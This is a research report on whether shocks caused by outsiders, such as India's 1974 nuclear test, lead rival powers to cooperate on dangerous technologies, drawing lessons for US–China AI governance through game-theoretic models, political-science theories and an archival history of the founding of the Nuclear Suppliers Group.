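# When third-party shocks push rival powers toward cooperation on dangerous technology

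## What counts as a third-party shock, and what counts as cooperation

Rival powers have sometimes agreed to restrain a dangerous technology after an outsider tested it, used it or had an accident with it. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on common rules for nuclear exports after India's 1974 nuclear test, and Western governments tightened controls on chemical exports after Iraq's chemical attacks in the 1980s. Such episodes are puzzling because the rivals were still competing over the same kinds of technology.

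Many writers on artificial intelligence expect the United States and China to agree on limits only after something goes wrong. "Major change in the institutions of global order requires crisis," according to *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a paper on AI governance in a divided world. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a study for the London institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue more cautiously that a crisis could create a narrow opening for agreement, but that not every crisis does. Testing either claim requires a definition of a crisis, a scale for measuring cooperation, and a way to tell whether the crisis led to the cooperation.

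### The shock

A third-party shock is a sudden event that comes mainly from someone other than the two rivals and changes how both see a technology's danger. It is closely related to what political scientists call a focusing event, a visible event that moves a problem up the political agenda. Under Thomas Birkland's standard definition, as set out in *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), a focusing event is sudden, fairly rare, harmful or suggestive of future harm, concentrated on some place or community, and known to officials and the public at almost the same time. A third-party shock need not meet the last condition, since an intelligence agency may find a hidden weapons programme long before the public learns of it.

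Scholars of rivalry use "shock" much more broadly than this report does. *The Initiation and Termination of Enduring Rivalries* (Goertz and Diehl 1995) ties the beginning and end of long rivalries to upheavals such as world wars and territorial changes. Such upheavals can change the whole relationship between two states, whereas a third-party shock changes how they see one technology while the rivalry continues.

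Some shocks are capability demonstrations, which show that an actor can now do something dangerous, whether or not anyone comes to harm. India's 1974 test was one. Others are incidents, which do harm or nearly do:

- hostile use, such as Iraq's chemical attacks;
- an accident, such as the meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan in 2011;
- the discovery of a hidden programme, such as the nuclear weapons effort that came to light in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War.

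The kind of shock matters because each exposes a different weakness. A demonstration shows that a technology is feasible, while an accident shows that its owner can lose control of it. The discovery of a secret programme shows that existing checks failed, and often where they failed. Iraq had built its secret nuclear programme partly with dual-use goods, which have both civilian and weapons uses. The main nuclear exporters therefore added a list of such goods to their common rules in 1992, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group*.

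Shocks that one of the rivals causes belong in a separate class. The Option Space, an online publication on AI and geopolitics, includes the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and the Chernobyl reactor disaster of 1986 in its survey of "warning shots". Both led to agreements, including two binding conventions within five months of Chernobyl. But the Soviet leadership first tried to conceal the disaster, and acknowledged it only after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the radiation and Sweden had pressed Moscow. A government that caused the event has reason to limit blame and protect secrets, and its rival has a grievance. When an outsider is responsible, neither rival has to admit fault before the two can talk. Rival-caused shocks are therefore useful for comparison, but evidence from them does not apply directly to third-party shocks.

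The word "mainly" in the definition allows for some help from the rivals, since outsiders often build with equipment that the great powers sold them. An event that starts with a private company in one rival's territory is harder to classify, and with AI such events will be common. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that the companies that build frontier systems and make the chips for them are overwhelmingly in the United States and China, and that private companies make the most consequential decisions outside China's state-directed laboratories. In May 2026 Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* suggested that Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities from the American company Anthropic, was pushing Washington toward talks with Beijing. A September 2026 column in the Jewish World Review called a cyberattack linked to an agent from OpenAI, another American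 company, a "warning shot". Neither event was an act of the US government, but Beijing also sees a leap in an American company's abilities as a leap in American power. Such an event works as a third-party shock only to the extent that the other government believes the company acted on its own.

Accidents of unknown origin raise a similar difficulty. Investigators could trace Chernobyl's fallout to a Soviet reactor, whereas the origin of COVID-19, natural spillover or a laboratory accident, became a matter of dispute between Washington and Beijing. The Option Space counts that dispute among the barriers to the quick technical cooperation that followed Chernobyl. AI may make the problem worse. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, warns that governments may find it harder to tell a malfunction from a deliberate attack. The danger is misattribution, which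 means blaming an event on the wrong actor. What the two governments believed at the time therefore has to enter the classification alongside what investigators later established. (COVID-19 is a doubtful shock on other grounds too: DeLeo and colleagues find that it was neither sudden nor unexpected by experts.)

### The degrees of cooperation

Cooperation between rivals ranges from a telephone line to a treaty with inspectors. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) use "cooperation" to cover both coordination, in which the parties acknowledge shared views or pursue common goals separately and in parallel, and collaboration, in which they pursue those goals jointly. Most of what rivals do after a shock is coordination. A finer scale follows.

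| Degree | What the rivals do | What holds them to it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing a warning | Tell each other of a danger, or set up a line for doing so | Self-interest | Moscow–Washington hotline, 1963 |
| Parallel restraint | Limit themselves, each for its own reasons | At most, an expectation about the other | US and Soviet withdrawals of non-strategic nuclear weapons, 1991 |
| Joint statement | Put a common position in writing | A political obligation | US–China agreement on human control over nuclear use, 2024 |
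| Supplier guidelines | Apply common rules to their own exports | A political obligation, plus each state's own export law | Nuclear Suppliers Group guidelines, 1978 |
| Verified treaty | Accept legal limits and checks on compliance | A legal obligation and verification | START I, 1991 |

Rivals usually start low on this scale. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*, an article from GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva, says that states "almost never begin" with a comprehensive regime for a new technology. The article favours starting with a standard definition of a critical AI incident and a deadline of about 72 hours for companies to report one. An incident channel, an agreed line for two governments to tell each other of serious AI incidents, would sit on the lowest step.

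Parallel restraint is the hardest degree of cooperation to recognise, because two states that hold back at the same time may simply have the same budget problems. *Arms Control without Treaties?* (Bunn and Holloway, 1998) describes three ways one state's restraint can prompt its rival's. A state that is willing to take 50 warheads off its missiles, for example, can announce the cut, invite the rival to follow, and take further steps even if the rival doesn't respond at first. It can make the cut, let the rival notice, and wait for an equivalent cut before going further. Or it can offer the cut only if the rival does something specific in return. Bunn and Holloway add that in most cases where cooperation resulted, the two sides had talked before either acted. A record of such talks is therefore good evidence that matching restraint was more than coincidence.

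Supplier guidelines rest on three older instruments. Export controls are national laws that require a seller to get a government licence before sending listed goods or knowledge abroad. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 commits states without nuclear weapons not to acquire them, in exchange for access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise by the nuclear powers to negotiate toward disarmament. Safeguards are the international inspections and accounting that check whether nuclear material stays in peaceful use. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) at a Glance*, the International Atomic Energy Agency carries them out with inspectors, remote monitoring and seals. Under the suppliers' guidelines, each member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group promises to write the same conditions into its own export controls, including safeguards in the buying country,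 and not to sell what another member has refused to sell. Participation is voluntary, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2023) counts 48 participating governments.

Under such guidelines, the rivals lose some sales but keep their own arsenals intact, so they are more likely to respond to an outsider's act with guidelines than with limits on themselves. Current proposals for AI follow the same logic. Tsinghua CISS sees the clearest opening for early US–Chinese cooperation in preventing misuse by non-state actors. But supplier guidelines depend on a seller who can refuse a buyer. Once an open-weight AI model is published, anyone can download its parameters, so the release cannot be undone and no seller can refuse access.

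### Four questions for each case

An agreement that follows a shock may owe little to it. Four questions help to find out how much.

*Was the idea already under discussion?* The treaty that phased out ozone-destroying chemicals came in 1987, two years after scientists discovered the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. But researchers had described the danger in 1974, the UN's environment programme had built a negotiating framework, and the chemical company DuPont had profitable substitutes ready. With so much in place, the shock may have changed only the date of the treaty, though that could still be a large effect. The Option Space argues that shocks produce agreements mainly when institutions and solutions already exist, so a shock can still be a cause when the idea was already under discussion. To judge its effect, one has to ask how fast the talks were moving before the event.

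A case counts as cooperation between rivals only if the rivals themselves coordinated. Allies cooperate for many reasons, so a rule among them is weak evidence of cooperation between rivals. Secondary accounts can blur this distinction. The Arms Control Association's short history of the Nuclear Suppliers Group lists six founding countries, all from the American side of the Cold War, and omits the Soviet Union, which also attended the first meetings in 1975. A reader who relied on that list would mistake the group for cooperation among allies. The opposite mistake is to count a broad multilateral agreement as cooperation between rivals when one of them stayed out, as the United States did with the World Health Organization's 2025 pandemic agreement.

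*What did the agreement change in practice?* Governments may agree to do what they already intended to do. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, define the depth of cooperation as the extent to which a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. High compliance may only mean that a treaty required little change. Shallow agreements are tempting because deeper ones give each side more to gain by cheating, and so need stronger enforcement, which rivals seldom have. In the paper's model of two states bargaining over tariffs, a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent survives if each side can punish cheating for two periods, but even permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. Nobody can observe what states would have done without a treaty, so Downs and colleagues suggest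 two rough substitutes, the situation at the time of signing and the trend in the years before it.

*Did it last?* Public attention fades, and Wilkinson and colleagues warn that the opportunity a crisis creates ends as old interests regroup or a new crisis takes over. Formality doesn't reliably predict whether a measure will last. START II, a signed treaty to reduce US and Russian strategic weapons, went to the Russian parliament in June 1995 and was still waiting there when Bunn and Holloway wrote in 1998. The 1991 withdrawals, which no treaty required, had gone ahead without waiting for a legislature. Such informal measures are also easier to reverse, so the better test is whether the rivals kept to them after relations soured.

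### Why the successes mislead on their own

Even a famous success that satisfies all four questions doesn't show that shocks bring rivals together. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, illustrated the problem with a theory from development economics. Scholars had studied five fast-growing economies, including Taiwan and Brazil, found that all five tightly controlled labour unions, and concluded that repressing labour helped growth. Geddes scored developing countries from 1 to 4 on labour repression and compared the scores with their growth from 1960 to 1982. Among East Asian countries, repression accounted for 56 percent of the variation in growth, which seemed to support the theory. In the wider sample, which included slow-growing countries, the figure fell to 7 percent, and more repression went with slightly slower growth. The earlier studies had left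 out the many countries that repressed labour and stayed poor.

Some shocks produced little or no cooperation. Fukushima received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl, yet it led only to a non-binding action plan. The Ebola epidemic of 2014 brought calls for better coordination but no new binding agreement. Shocks like these are easily overlooked because they leave behind no institution to record them, whereas the Nuclear Suppliers Group traces its own origin to the 1974 explosion in *Why was the NSG created?* Even a deliberate search can favour well-known cases. The Option Space rightly chose cases that were followed by differing amounts of cooperation, but it also favoured those that writers on AI governance often cite.

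Definitions can introduce the same bias unnoticed. In *Political shocks in foreign policy and international politics*, Gordell and Volgy separate potential shocks from actual ones, which they identify by abrupt changes in foreign policy. That method suits a study of how policy shifts, but it would invalidate a test of whether shocks cause cooperation, because an event with no effect on policy would not count as a shock. Similarly, Birkland calls focusing events "potential" because nobody can know in advance how much attention an event will attract. The comparison therefore has to include events that looked alarming at the time but changed neither minds nor policies.

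The set of cases also has to include cooperation without any shock. The Antarctic and Outer Space treaties came before any major disaster in either place, which counts against the claim that great change requires a crisis. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. Bucknall and colleagues attribute this to a shared interest in avoiding accidental escalation.

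Which events to count as third-party shocks is debatable. *Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on selection bias in case studies, attributes some disputes over such bias to disagreement about the appropriate frame of comparison. Counting every disaster would obscure the effect of shocks by including events that gave two rivals nothing to coordinate about, such as a dam failure in a single country. A fairer set consists of sudden events, caused mainly by outsiders, that involved a technology both rivals had reason to fear in the hands of others.

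## Why a shock might change what rivals choose: the theory

A power that fears the spread of a technology may still sell it, because the seller gains money and influence while both rivals share the danger. If it refuses, its rival may make the sale instead. A shock can change this calculation, but whether it leads to cooperation depends on what each rival expects the other to do.

### A game with two suppliers

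Suppose two rivals can each supply a third country with a sensitive technology. A rival gains g if it alone supplies it and g/2 if both do. If one or both supply it, a disaster occurs with probability p and each rival loses h, so each expects to lose p·h whoever made the sale. Let g = 4 and h = 20.

| | p = 0.15 (expected harm 3) | p = 0.4 (expected harm 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 each | 0 each |
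| One supplies alone | 1 for the supplier, −3 for the other | −4 for the supplier, −8 for the other |
| Both supply | −1 each | −6 each |

At p = 0.15, the rivals face a prisoner's dilemma. If one holds back, the other gets 1 by selling and 0 by holding back. If one sells, the other gets −1 by selling and −3 by holding back. Selling is better either way, so both sell and get −1, although each would get 0 if both held back.

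Now suppose that a test or an accident convinces both rivals that p is really 0.4. A rival that expects restraint now does best to hold back, because selling alone would leave it 4 worse off. But a rival that expects the other to sell still does better by selling too (−6 against −8), because it faces the harm either way and selling at least gains it half the market. Mutual restraint and mutual supply are therefore both stable. The shock has turned the dilemma into an assurance problem, in which each side prefers restraint only if the other is restrained.

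Restraint becomes stable once p·h exceeds g, which here means p above 0.2. Mutual supply also remains stable however large the shock, because joining an existing trade always brings in g/2. But a larger shock reduces the trust that restraint requires. At p = 0.25, a rival should hold back only if it thinks the other is at least two-thirds likely to do the same; at p = 0.4, one-third is enough. Promises don't help much, because a rival that secretly plans to sell also wants the other to hold back, so it too would promise restraint. Refusing an export licence or cancelling a contract is more convincing.

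Rivals can also escape the original dilemma without a shock. If they face the same choice every year and can see each other's sales, each can threaten to resume selling if the other does. At p = 0.15, a rival that resumes selling first gains 1 once and then loses 1 in every later year. The threat works as long as the rivals value each year at least half as much as the year before it.

A single supplier outside the deal can undo all this. Suppose p is 0.4, a third supplier sells whatever the rivals do, and all sellers split the market equally. A rival that holds back loses 8. It loses only 6 if it sells while the other rival holds back, and about 6.7 if both rivals sell. Selling is again the better choice at any level of danger. In the 1970s, France was the obvious candidate to be that supplier. The rivals have good reason to bring the supplier into the deal. Even if they paid it the full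 4 that it could earn by selling alone, each would lose 2 instead of about 6.7. They can safely ignore it only if its goods are so much less dangerous than theirs that a sale by either rival would raise the probability of disaster by more than 0.1.

Unequal harm causes a different problem. Let p be 0.4 again, with h = 20 for one rival and h = 5 for the other. The less exposed rival expects to lose only 2 from a sale. It nets 2 if it sells alone and breaks even if both sell, so it sells whatever the other does. The more exposed rival then sells as well and ends up with −6. Without a concession, the less exposed rival would hold back only if p rose above 0.8. The more exposed rival could persuade it to hold back by offering a concession worth more than 2, and would benefit if the concession lowered its own payoff by less than 6. A shock that frightens one rival much more than the other is therefore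 likely to lead to bargaining over concessions, and possibly to threats.

The game does not explain where the beliefs come from, and it treats each government as a single decision-maker. Four accounts from political science fill these gaps in different ways.

### Superpower collusion

Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, set out to explain why the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to keep nuclear weapons from other states, including their own allies. They call this collusion because the two powers reached their understanding in private, sometimes disguised it, and acted at the expense of certain other states. The argument runs as follows:

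1. Until well into the 1960s, each superpower saw advantages in letting some of its allies have the bomb.
2. France and China then acquired it and became much more difficult allies.
3. If one superpower armed its friends, the other would do the same. Neither would gain much of an edge, and both would lose influence over their allies.
4. Both were therefore better off if nobody else got the bomb, but neither would enforce that rule alone while the other took advantage.
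5. They could afford to coerce only a few holdouts, so most states had to comply willingly.

In the supplier game, this experience lowered the gain from selling alone (g) as well as raising the expected harm (p·h). If g falls from 4 to 2, restraint becomes stable even at p = 0.15, because the expected harm of 3 now exceeds the gain. Rivals can therefore reach an assurance problem by learning that their clients are ungrateful, even if they don't come to see the technology as more dangerous.

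Coe and Vaynman find support for the theory in a data set of how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The historian James Cameron (2020) similarly argues in *What History Can Teach* that the two powers used arms control partly to contain challenges to their joint dominance.

The main objection is that something else drove the two powers together. The historian Leopoldo Nuti, reviewing the 2015 article in *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald 2017), argues that unruly allies were not the key factor. In his account, once the Soviet Union could strike American territory, both powers needed to stabilise Europe, and for Moscow that meant above all keeping nuclear weapons from West Germany. Nuti cites a Soviet diplomat at the United Nations who called the treaty "directed against the FRG", meaning West Germany, and thought that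 an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no serious tension. If Nuti is right, non-proliferation was partly a by-product of the nuclear balance, and events in third countries mattered less than they seem to. His objection is strong on why the superpowers changed course in the 1960s, but it does less to weaken the claim that neither could stop the spread alone once both wanted to.

The theory also assumes two dominant powers. Julia Macdonald asks in the same forum whether rising powers such as China will want to collude with Washington as the Soviet Union did. In a January 2026 brief, the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank, describes Russia and China as undermining non-proliferation efforts that the superpowers once led together.

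### Shocks and stalled negotiations

Oran Young, a political scientist who studied agreements on natural resources, made the most direct claim about shocks. *The politics of international regime formation* (Young, 1989) proposed that outside shocks or crises make negotiations over a regime more likely to succeed. *The Study of International Regimes* (Levy, Young and Zürn, 1995) defines a regime as a set of agreed principles, rules and procedures that governs how states deal with one another on a particular issue.

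Young assumes that states create most regimes by bargaining, and that everyone whose participation matters has to consent. The parties are also unsure how the rules will affect them years later. That uncertainty makes even-handed rules easier to accept, but it gives nobody a reason to hurry. A shock from outside the talks makes delay look damaging, and parties that were holding out for better terms settle. Agreement is often slow. Levy and colleagues note that it took two decades or more on Antarctica and on the northern fur seal.

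A shock can also break up an existing regime, since an event that exposes a weakness in the rules can persuade governments to abandon them rather than strengthen them. Young acknowledges this in a note on the fur seal agreement. When the seal population fell sharply in the 1980s, many American animal-rights advocates concluded that the regime was inadequate, and the United States then refused to ratify a 1984 protocol that would have extended it.

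Levy and colleagues also distinguish the stage when an issue reaches the top of the international agenda from the stage when states choose the rules. A shock may do a lot to move an issue up the agenda but very little to settle the rules, because governments still have to agree on who gives up what.

Governments also seldom know the odds. Ivaylo Iaydjiev, who studied the diplomacy of the 2008 financial crisis, argues in *Understanding Crisis-Induced Change in Global Governance* that theories of institutional change handle crises badly because they treat uncertainty as if it were calculable risk. The supplier game makes this simplification when both rivals move from p = 0.15 to p = 0.4. After a real accident, one government might conclude that the danger is 0.4 and the other that it is still 0.15. The second government would go on selling, and the first, seeing this, would do the same. So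 a shock has to bring the rivals' estimates closer together as well as raise them.

Power may also shift at the same time as a shock. Young (1982) listed outside forces, shifts in power and internal contradictions as separate sources of pressure on existing regimes. A historian who credits a test or an accident with producing an agreement therefore needs to rule out shifts in power and internal contradictions, as Nuti's point about the Soviet arsenal illustrates.

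### Attention and policy windows

Birkland's work on focusing events offers an explanation based on attention inside states rather than bargaining between them. Officials can deal with only a few problems at once, so most dangers have to wait. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon described how problems, proposed solutions and political conditions develop largely independently. Sometimes a crisis or a change of government brings them together and opens a "policy window". Advocates can then present a proposal they have promoted for years as the answer to the current problem, but once the window closes they have to wait for another.

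Kingdon was writing about policy within the United States. Cooperation between rivals requires policy windows to open in both capitals at about the same time, and advocates in each with compatible proposals. In a state without a free press, the event has to catch the leaders' attention, whether or not the public hears of it.

Nicholas Miller's book *Stopping the Bomb* (2018) applies similar reasoning to American nuclear policy. Miller argues that the Chinese test of 1964 and the Indian test of 1974 made US officials expect other states to follow, which focused the government's attention on proliferation and strengthened officials who had long wanted a stricter policy (see the roundtable on the book by Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019). American intelligence had foreseen the Chinese test, but still changed its forecast for India afterwards. In 1963 analysts thought India probably would not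 respond to a Chinese test with a weapons programme. After the test they put the chances at better than even.

Coe replies that the tests may have mattered because of what they revealed. China's test showed that a country with modest industry could build a bomb, and India's showed that peaceful nuclear exports could contribute to one. Much of Washington's response was aimed at these gaps, which a government might want to close even if it expected no other state to follow. Another reviewer, Matthew Fuhrmann, points out that American policy slackened again under President Nixon soon after the advances of 1964–68. Miller answers that the treaty from that period has lasted. Both can be right if attention fades quickly but the laws and institutions it produced are hard to abolish.

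A window also doesn't make a proposal acceptable to the other side. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews studies of the years after the first atomic bombs, when governments seriously discussed plans that would normally have seemed naive. Most of the ambitious proposals failed, including the American Baruch Plan, which would have given an international body control of all dangerous nuclear activity. According to one of the studies, the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American nuclear dominance.

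### A common enemy

The oldest of the four ideas is that a shared threat brings enemies together. It assumes that an outsider endangers both rivals, that both consider this danger more urgent than their own quarrel, and that acting together works better than acting separately. Under those conditions, the rivals cooperate for as long as the outsider remains the greater worry, even if they never come to trust each other.

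Distrust may even make rivals contribute more to a shared effort. Niou and Zeigler's *External Threat, Internal Rivalry, and Alliance Formation* models enemies who ally against a common threat while remaining wary of each other. In the model, rivalry within the alliance makes the partners commit more resources and free ride less, which improves their chances of winning. The weaker partner commits a larger share of its resources than the stronger one does, whereas in standard theories of alliances small partners free ride the most.

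But the outsider is often a friend of one of the rivals. Nuti, drawing on research by the historian Balazs Szalontai, notes that Moscow did not criticise India's 1974 test, partly because a nuclear India might help balance China. Washington and Moscow could both dislike the spread of nuclear weapons without both regarding India as an enemy. The idea also fits accidents poorly, because a reactor fire or an escaped pathogen is not an enemy the rivals can unite against. And an outsider that understands the rivalry may try to exploit it, in the worst case by provoking a war between the two, which strategists call catalytic war.

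### Why willing rivals may still fail to agree

Even if a shock persuades both rivals to hold back, each still has to find out whether the other is doing so. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main obstacle to limits on weapons, because inspections that would reveal cheating also reveal other military secrets. An agreement needs enough openness to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state could use what it learns to attack or out-arm the other. When deterring cheating takes more openness than is safe, no agreement is possible, even if both sides would gain from one.

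We can see how the minimum moves by putting invented numbers into a simplified version of their model. Suppose a year of secret work leaves a state 0.5 worse off and has a 10 percent chance of producing a weapon that would make it 30 better off than if it were caught. The deal is worth 10 to the state, which loses that amount if exposed. A successful programme becomes known at once, and inspectors catch one that has not yet succeeded with probability t. Cheating leaves the state no better off if (0.1 + 0.9t) × 10 is at least 0.1 × 30 − 0.5, so inspectors need to catch about 17 percent of unfinished programmes. If the chance of success is 30 percent and everything else stays the same, they need to catch 79 percent. If inspections that catch more than 50 percent would expose the state to attack, only the first deal is possible.

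Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in arms races that account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships, which spies could count in the shipyards. They did not agree to limit aircraft, partly because civilian factories could switch to military production. Inspections might have solved this problem, but Britain feared they would reveal how low its stocks had fallen.

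Iraq is a starker example. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and of the office responsible for his personal security. Saddam had reason to be suspicious, because the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and the United States was trying to overthrow his government. Senior American officials took the obstruction as proof that Iraq was hiding weapons.

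Rivals can sometimes resolve this trade-off. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections for a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, then realised that it could not accept them on its own territory. The 1987 treaty relied on narrower inspections. At one production site, a sensor checked whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third party trusted by both sides could also do the monitoring and report only whether each side was complying.

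A shock can therefore make rivals more willing to limit a weapon while making the limit harder to verify. If a test reveals a quicker route to a bomb, secret work is more likely to succeed, so an agreement needs more inspection. Export rules largely avoid this problem because inspections fall mostly on the buyer, whose secrets neither rival has to protect, and many sales are visible from outside. This is another reason to expect rivals to agree on supplier guidelines before they limit their own arsenals.

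Dual-use technologies are relatively hard to limit because inspectors have trouble telling permitted work from cheating. For this reason, Coe and Vaynman expect cyber weapons to be harder to limit than warships. Bucknall and colleagues warn that joint work on testing AI models for chemical, biological or nuclear capabilities could leak national security information. They consider research on verification methods safer to cooperate on.

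### What the accounts predict

All four accounts imply that records from both capitals should show officials reassessing the danger, or the value of spreading the technology, after the event and before policy changes. If officials in only one capital reassessed, any agreement should include a concession to the other capital. The supplier game also predicts that talks that failed before a shock may succeed afterwards with much the same proposals. This is because a shock can lead a rival that would have sold in any case to hold back if it can trust the other, which makes reassurance useful.

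The accounts differ on which events should lead to cooperation, and on how long it should last.

| Account | Expected pattern | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Superpower collusion | Private coordination, with each rival restraining its own allies | One rival makes exceptions for its friends while the other doesn't |
| Shocks and negotiation | Talks already under way speed up | Agreement comes no sooner than earlier progress would suggest |
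| Policy windows | Fast action on proposals already drafted, then fading interest | Cooperation begins long after attention has moved on |
| Common enemy | Cooperation against outsiders that both rivals fear, for as long as they fear them | Equal cooperation against a friend of one rival |

Two kinds of event distinguish the accounts especially well. The first is a shock caused by an ally of one rival. Collusion theory predicts that this rival will help restrain its ally, while under the common-enemy account it has little reason to. The second is a hidden programme known only to the two rivals' intelligence services. Fear of the programme could still bring the rivals together, but without public alarm to open a window, any cooperation would have to begin with the few officials who had seen the intelligence.

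## India's 1974 nuclear test and the Nuclear Suppliers Group

The Nuclear Suppliers Group traces its origin to 18 May 1974, when India set off a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert. According to American government files, President Nixon had already ordered officials in October 1973 to work out what the United States and other exporters could do about the dangers of a fast-growing nuclear power industry. The officials had a plan ready eight weeks before India's test.

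### The plan of March 1974

The plan came from the National Security Council's Under Secretaries Committee, a group of senior officials from several agencies. India appears in it mainly as a difficult customer that had wanted American help with a reactor and a heavy water plant but would not accept safeguards on them. The committee was more concerned about bomb material in general. Gulf, an American company, was offering foreign buyers a reactor that ran on highly enriched uranium, and ordinary power reactors would soon be producing plutonium in many countries. *Memorandum From Michael Guhin of the National Security Council Staff* predicted that hundreds of thousands of kilograms of both materials combined would become available within two decades.

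A country could also buy the means to make these materials itself. An enrichment plant concentrates the uranium isotope used in bombs, and a reprocessing plant separates plutonium from used reactor fuel. In *Action Plan for Implementing NSDM 235* (1974), the committee warned that the spread of such plants would come to dominate the problem.

Existing rules covered nuclear exports only in part. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty may export nuclear equipment to states without nuclear weapons only under safeguards, but the treaty does not list the equipment. Fifteen exporting countries had spent three years drawing up a list in the Zangger Committee. It became known as the trigger list because the sale of any item on it triggers safeguards. The items ranged from reactor vessels and heavy water to complete enrichment and reprocessing plants. But a company could still sell the know-how for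 such a plant without safeguards, since the treaty's export clause covers only equipment and material. France had signed neither the treaty nor the list, and several members of the committee said they would not finally accept the list unless France did.

The Under Secretaries Committee therefore recommended talks with other exporters. Its chairman, Kenneth Rush, forwarded the plan to Nixon in April in *Memorandum NSC–U/DM–122*, giving West Germany, France, Canada, Britain, Japan and the Soviet Union as examples. These six countries and the United States founded the Nuclear Suppliers Group a year later.

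The committee wanted to talk to exporters one at a time or in small groups rather than at a conference. It would begin with Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands, which were jointly developing the gas centrifuge for enriching uranium, then move on to France, South Africa, Japan and "possibly ultimately the USSR". The Soviet Union came last because the committee thought it very unlikely to spread the technology.

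### Where India's plutonium came from

India made its device with help from two of these exporters. Canada supplied the CIRUS research reactor as development aid in the 1950s, and the United States sold India heavy water for it under a 1960 contract. Heavy water slows neutrons so well that a reactor can run on natural uranium instead of enriched fuel. Used fuel from such a reactor contains plutonium, and by 1964 India had its own plant to separate it. No inspectors checked CIRUS, partly because Canada and India had agreed on the transfer before the International Atomic Energy Agency existed.

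India called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion that could be useful in mining and earth-moving. The United States had already told India in November 1970 that it would not regard explosives made with CIRUS plutonium as research into peaceful uses. After the test, American officials believed India had broken the terms of the heavy water sale.

India may not have broken international law. Sarkar (2012), in *India’s Nuclear Limbo as a Normative Challenge to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime*, points out that India had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, that the test ban treaty it had joined allowed underground explosions, and that both superpowers had their own peaceful explosion programmes. On this view, the exporters wrote new rules after the test that reserved peaceful explosions for countries that already had the bomb. Sarkar adds that India did not build an arsenal in the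 following years, although many Western officials assumed that any country able to build one would.

Before the test, the State Department's *Response to National Security Study Memorandum 156* had already concluded that India could test at short notice, though it found no firm evidence that Prime Minister Indira Gandhi had decided to. India was the first country to carry out a test with equipment and material supplied for peaceful use, in this case by two Western governments. A month after the test, Henry Kissinger, who was both secretary of state and national security adviser, admitted to Canada's foreign minister that American safeguards had been "lousy" too.

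### From a policy review to a conference

Kissinger at first wanted to do very little. In a cable on 19 May, he called it "highly unwise to organize a worldwide reaction" (Kissinger 1974). He argued that a campaign would antagonise India for no benefit and would hardly affect other countries' programmes. He asked instead for a full review of American policy, to avoid "shooting from the hip".

For the next two months the government worked on two tracks. On the first, it went ahead with the plan from March. Nixon approved the talks with other exporters, and Kissinger issued the order on 3 June as *National Security Decision Memorandum 255* (1974), which does not mention India. On the second, officials carried out the review that Kissinger had ordered because of the test. They began by asking whether stopping the spread of nuclear weapons was still "a feasible as well as desirable goal", according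 to their June draft, *U.S. Non-Proliferation Policy*.

In July 1974, a State Department paper recommended a forum where nuclear exporters could develop common policies, and identified French reluctance as the greatest potential obstacle. On 2 August, Kissinger told his staff to go ahead, beginning with Moscow and Paris. Documents that historian William Burr collected for the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014) show that Kissinger still didn't want the United States "charging around the world, like Don Quixote". He reasoned that new nuclear powers would threaten many other countries before they threatened America, so those countries should share the work.

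Kissinger then had to choose between a quiet meeting of seven major suppliers and a public conference of sixteen or more countries. Fred Iklé, head of the government's arms control agency, and Winston Lord, the State Department's head of policy planning, set out the arguments in *Action Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*. A large conference would look less like a cartel, but it would have to include India, which they expected to play "a spoiling role", and some governments would be more willing to practise restraint than to promise it in public. They planned to tell China in advance and invite it, though they doubted it would come. On 7 September, Kissinger chose the small meeting. In a footnote, Iklé and Lord wrote that the talks already under way with other governments partly carried out the order of 3 June.

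### Moscow

Kissinger and the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, exchanged notes in August and September, according to the Ford Library's *Nuclear Export Controls and Non-Proliferation*, a paper on the talks that followed. This was before Washington sent its Moscow embassy the 17 October telegram that is often treated as the first approach to the Soviet Union. When the two men met in the Oval Office in September, Kissinger complained that countries were competing to sell reactors, and that France had sold four to Iran with safeguards unknown to Washington, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. "If we two can agree on safeguards", he told Gromyko, they could then go to the Europeans.

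In the October talks, the Soviet side was quite willing to go beyond the trigger list and discuss enrichment and reprocessing technology, as well as special limits on sales to regions such as the Middle East. The two sides differed mainly over who should take part. Gromyko's note had suggested that Moscow might prefer a deal between the two powers alone, while Washington insisted on including other exporters, who could otherwise undercut both powers. By 21 December the Soviet Union had agreed to attend a conference.

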